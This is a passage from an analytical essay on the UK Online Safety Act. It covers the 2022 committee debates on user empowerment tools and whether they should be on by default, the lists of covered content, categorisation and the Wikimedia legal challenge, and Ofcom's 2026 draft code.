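The committee had changed the basis for choosing these companies. Scully said the test should be their influence over public debate rather than the risk from content harmful to adults. Regulations in early 2025 set the thresholds by number of UK users and features such as recommendation systems.

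The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, challenged the regulations in court. It feared that Wikipedia would fall into Category 1 and that the duties on verifying users' identities would endanger its volunteer editors. The High Court dismissed the claim in August 2025, but warned that its ruling did not give Ofcom and ministers a "green light" to impose rules that would seriously impede Wikipedia.

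Ofcom planned to publish the register in summer 2025 but moved the date to July 2026 after the legal challenge. Even on that timetable, the largest platforms would have had neither duty for nearly three years after Royal Assent.

### Changes to platforms' rules in 2025

Large platforms have relaxed some of their rules, much as Davies-Jones predicted. In January 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced that it was lifting several restrictions on speech about subjects such as immigration and gender. It also ended its fact-checking programme in the United States. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, argued that people should be able to say on its platforms what they could say on television or in Congress. Donelan had defended the removal of the adult safety duties in similar terms.

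In September 2025, YouTube's parent company told a US congressional committee that it would let some banned creators return. They had lost their channels for repeatedly breaking rules on covid and elections that YouTube had since dropped.

These changes confirm that platforms can drop rules protecting adults, and that large advertising businesses are willing to do so. They do not show that a duty to enforce rules leads companies to have fewer of them, because that duty was not yet in force in the UK. American politics is a more likely explanation, as Meta announced its changes two weeks before Trump returned to the presidency.

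Platforms did not relax all their rules. Meta said it would not change how it treated content encouraging suicide, self-injury or eating disorders. In June 2025 TikTok blocked searches for "SkinnyTok", a hashtag associated with extreme weight loss, after European regulators raised concerns about it.

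## Whether adults should have to switch on their own protection

The third part of the triple shield, the user empowerment tools, deals with lawful posts that a platform's own rules allow. The committee debated these tools, which were in clause 14, on the afternoon of 13 December 2022. Davies-Jones supported the tools but did not think they could replace duties on the platforms, and she wanted platforms to switch them on for everyone by default.

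### What the tools cover

The government's amendments to clause 14 added that the filters and warnings must work "effectively" and be easy to access. Companies have to provide them only as far as is proportionate.

The government's new list covers content that encourages, promotes or gives instructions for suicide, self-injury or eating disorders, and content that is abusive or incites hatred on grounds of race, religion, sex, sexual orientation, disability or gender reassignment. The full wording is in Hansard.

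Blackman was disappointed that the list left out gambling. She said that people with a gambling problem can ask their local betting shop to refuse their bets, but would have no right to filter out posts about poker sites. Another member replied that advertising rules already protect people who have excluded themselves from gambling. Blackman pointed out that a TikTok video on how to cheat at online poker is not an advert.

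Carnegie UK noticed that pornography and violent material were missing too. It warned that companies might break new clause 3 if they offered filters for a wider range of content without saying so in their terms of service.

### The burden on users

Davies-Jones complained that the government was replacing the adult safety duties with a duty that "puts the onus on the user to keep themselves safe". She cited the Antisemitism Policy Trust, a charity, which argued that user tools and platform duties should "work in tandem". The original bill had combined the two, and the government did not need to delete clauses 12 and 13 to keep the tools.

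A member who supported the changes wrongly said that the previous version had offered users no such tools. The amended clause did have one advantage, because it guaranteed that the tools would cover suicide, self-harm and eating disorders without ministers having to designate them first.

Scully described the tools as "a safety net" beneath the law and the platforms' own rules. He gave the example of a black footballer who could use them to avoid seeing racist abuse, while the authorities could still prosecute the people who sent it.

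The tool would spare the footballer some distress, but everyone else could still read the abuse, share it and act on it. Davies-Jones's objection is therefore strongest for abuse and hatred, where the danger often comes from other readers. A filter on Charlotte Nichols's account would not have stopped someone from reading conspiracy theories about her and coming to her office with a knife. The objection is weaker for posts that mainly harm the person reading them, such as those promoting starvation, because a working filter can prevent that harm.

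Davies-Jones overstated her case when she said that suicide, self-harm and eating disorder content would be "untouched", because the tools covered all three. But the posts would stay up, and adults who never switched on the tools would see as many of them as before, so her claim would have been right if she had limited it to those adults. However, a platform that chose to do nothing under clause 13 would have left the content untouched for everybody.

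Some digital rights campaigners were more hopeful. In *The return of the UK's Online Safety Bill*, Rowe (2022) thought the tools might give people more control and help vulnerable users protect themselves, but saw unanswered questions about how the tools would work and how they would affect public debate.

### Tools on by default

Labour's amendments 102 and 103 would have changed only a few words. Amendment 102 would have required the tools to be "in operation for" all adults instead of "made available to" them. Amendment 103 would have required platforms to explain how to "disapply" the tools instead of how to take advantage of them.

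Davies-Jones mainly argued that somebody who is suicidal or very isolated may not think of looking for a filter, whereas a "rational adult" who does not want one can easily turn it off. Carnegie UK made the same argument and added that if the tools are off by default, users may have to engage with harmful content before they can use them. It had worked with the MP Anna Turley in 2016 on a bill that would have required a default filter for threatening content.

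The argument for having the filter on by default works because an adult who dislikes it can turn it off in a minute, while someone in crisis could come to serious harm without it. But the default would do less for people who go looking for suicide content, since they could turn the filter off just as easily.

Kim Leadbeater, a Labour MP whose sister Jo Cox was murdered by a far-right extremist in 2016, supported the amendments because people who do not realise they are being radicalised will not change their settings to prevent it. She had met former extremists and learned that radicalisation often starts somewhere innocent, such as a Facebook group about local problems.

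Blackman said the amendments had "nothing to do with freedom of speech", because people could still post whatever they liked and others could choose whether to read it. Another member pointed out that many mobile networks already block adult content until a customer asks to see it. Scully replied that adults should choose for themselves and that a compulsory default would go against the aim of empowering them.

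Adults would have had a choice under either version, so Scully's reply is weak. But Blackman dismissed free speech too quickly, because there are two arguments for it that Scully didn't make. Many people never change a default setting, so a filter that is on by default could hide a lawful post from much of its audience without those readers having chosen that. Filters also make mistakes, and one aimed at eating disorder content might hide somebody's account of recovery.

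Davies-Jones feared that filters would create a "two-tier" internet in which people who used them would not know what everyone else was seeing. Switching filters on for all adults would put far more people in that position.

Scully then said that companies could also "choose to default it to be switched off in the first place". He did not make clear whether "it" meant the tools or the harmful content, but he probably meant the content, since he seemed to be offering reassurance that companies could protect users by default. Davies-Jones answered that nobody would need the bill if companies did the right thing. She pressed both amendments to a vote, and the committee rejected them.

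Blackman also asked for tools that adults with learning disabilities could understand. She said that somebody who joins TikTok to watch cat videos may never imagine that it also has eating disorder content to switch off. Scully said the bill already required companies to make the tools available to all adults and easy to access, and Blackman withdrew her amendment.

Labour tried again in the Commons on 17 January 2023 with Amendment 43, which would have required the tools, by then in clause 12, to be "in operation by default". The House defeated it by 316 votes to 237, according to *Online Safety Bill Remaining Stages* (Vaz, 2023), an account by a Labour MP who voted for the amendment. The government's majority was 11 votes larger than in that day's vote on minimum standards for terms of service.

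### Extremism, climate change and health

In committee, Labour had also tried to extend the list to content that incites hateful extremism, provides false information about climate change or is harmful to health. The definition of hateful extremism came from Sara Khan, a former government commissioner for countering extremism. It covered supremacist material that presents another group as a threat in order to encourage a climate of violence or destroy people's rights.

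Of these three, only health had been in the government's own plans. Its July 2022 list of priority content had six entries:

- online abuse and harassment
- intimate images, real or faked, that somebody shares without the consent of the person shown
- posts that promote self-harm
- posts that promote eating disorders
- suicide content that is not illegal
- health claims that are both harmful and demonstrably false, for example that drinking bleach cures cancer

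Davies-Jones said that the new list more or less reproduced the old one, with the "key and unexplained omission" of health. Intimate images had also gone, though Donelan had promised to deal with those through the criminal law.

Scully objected that a category of content "harmful to health" would cover an "unfeasibly large volume" of posts and might hide important medical advice. This is a fair criticism of Labour's wording, which did not require the content to be false and so could have covered a cocktail recipe. But the July wording was much narrower, and Scully did not explain why the government could not have used it. He pointed instead to the false communications offence and to a government unit that monitored disinformation and raised it with platforms.

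Scully said that Labour would make private companies "the arbiters of truth" on climate change. When a member challenged him, he said he was questioning who would decide what was false in a much wider debate, not whether climate change was happening. Deciding that is difficult, because a forecast of what a climate policy will cost can turn out to be badly wrong without being disinformation. But the July list would also have required companies to judge whether health claims were true, so the government had accepted some of this difficulty five months earlier.

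Davies-Jones cited research by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, on Facebook posts during the COP26 climate summit. Sceptical content received 12 times as much engagement as authoritative sources. This suggests that misleading posts can spread widely, but an optional filter is a poor remedy because people who believe a false claim have little reason to block it. Labour's longer list would have done much more against misinformation if the tools had also been on by default.

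Scully thought the existing categories would cover most hateful extremism, including antisemitic conspiracy theories and the promotion of racist ideologies. He was probably right about openly racist or misogynistic material. But the existing list would not cover hatred of people for their politics, and neither list would reliably cover the ambiguous first comments that Leadbeater described.

Davies-Jones asked Scully twice for the evidence behind the government's list. He replied only that its definitions struck "the right balance" and set a high threshold. Carnegie UK thought it was "not a particularly bad list", but objected that it was static and not based on a risk assessment.

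Davies-Jones also doubted whether a list should be in the bill, where it could not easily change with "the issues of the day". Her attempt to lengthen it is hard to reconcile with her argument that afternoon for regulating amplification instead of defining harmful content. She could reasonably try to improve a system she disliked, but each new category would have required companies to make more of the judgements about content that she wanted the bill to move away from. The committee voted against the addition.

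### What the Lords changed

When the bill reached the Lords, it did not require companies to assess how often adults encountered the listed content, or to ask users whether they wanted the tools. Amendments in the Lords added both duties but did not require the tools to be on by default. The Act's list still leaves out extremism and misinformation about climate change and health.

Section 15 of the Act lets companies decide whether each tool starts on or off. But they must try to offer every registered adult the "earliest possible opportunity" to keep or change that setting, and this duty continues until the user has made a choice about every tool.

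This addresses much of Davies-Jones's concern about people in crisis, who will no longer have to find the tools. It does less for someone who declines the tools while well and becomes ill years later, because the company does not have to ask again. The default will still matter if people dismiss the question without reading it.

Ofcom's draft *User Empowerment Assessment Guidance* (2026) explains the assessment required under section 14. Companies must estimate how likely adults are to encounter each kind of listed content. They must also consider how the service's algorithms, design and business model affect that likelihood, and whether a particular kind of content especially affects some people. They have to give Ofcom the full record and publish a summary in their terms of service.

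The new assessment restores much of the old clause 12, but section 14 does not require companies to consider how severe the harm to adults might be, as clause 12 did. The assessment also covers only the listed content, so it is unlikely to give Ofcom early warning of a new kind of harm.

### Ofcom's proposals

In December 2026 platforms still have no legal duty to offer the tools. Slaughter and May's *OSA categorisation* explains that the user empowerment duties will not apply until Ofcom's code of practice is in force, and that Ofcom has promised final versions by mid-2027. Companies already in Category 1 will have three months from when the final guidance is published to complete their first assessments. Some may not finish until autumn 2027, four years after the Act became law.

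Ofcom consulted on its drafts from 10 July to 2 October 2026, in *Giving users more choice, control and trust in their online experience* (2026). The drafts include guidance with examples of what does and does not count as the listed content. On 15 December 2022, Davies-Jones had welcomed the plan for such guidance but complained of "little assurance from the Minister" about how the tools would work in practice (Parallel Parliament).

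Ofcom's *Summary of each section* (2026) sets out eight measures for the code. Companies would:

- ask registered users whether to keep or change the default settings
- identify which content on the service is of a listed kind
- let adults choose not to encounter it
- let adults choose a warning, for example a blurred image
- let adults report it
- let users block or mute accounts, including all accounts they are not connected to
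- let users turn off comments on their own posts
- let users filter out people who have not verified their identity

The measure on defaults repeats what the Act says and does not recommend that the tools be on by default. A platform could comply by leaving every filter off and asking each user once whether to turn them on.

Ofcom also proposes to exempt platforms from the measures on identifying, avoiding, flagging and reporting the listed content if their terms of service prohibit all of it. The exemption would give companies a reason to ban lawful content, which the government said it wanted to avoid when it removed the adult safety duties. Companies that did so would have to enforce the ban, but users would have no right to a filter for the posts that moderators missed. Ofcom accepts that companies' systems will miss some of this content, so it would still require these platforms to offer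 blocking, muting and control over comments.
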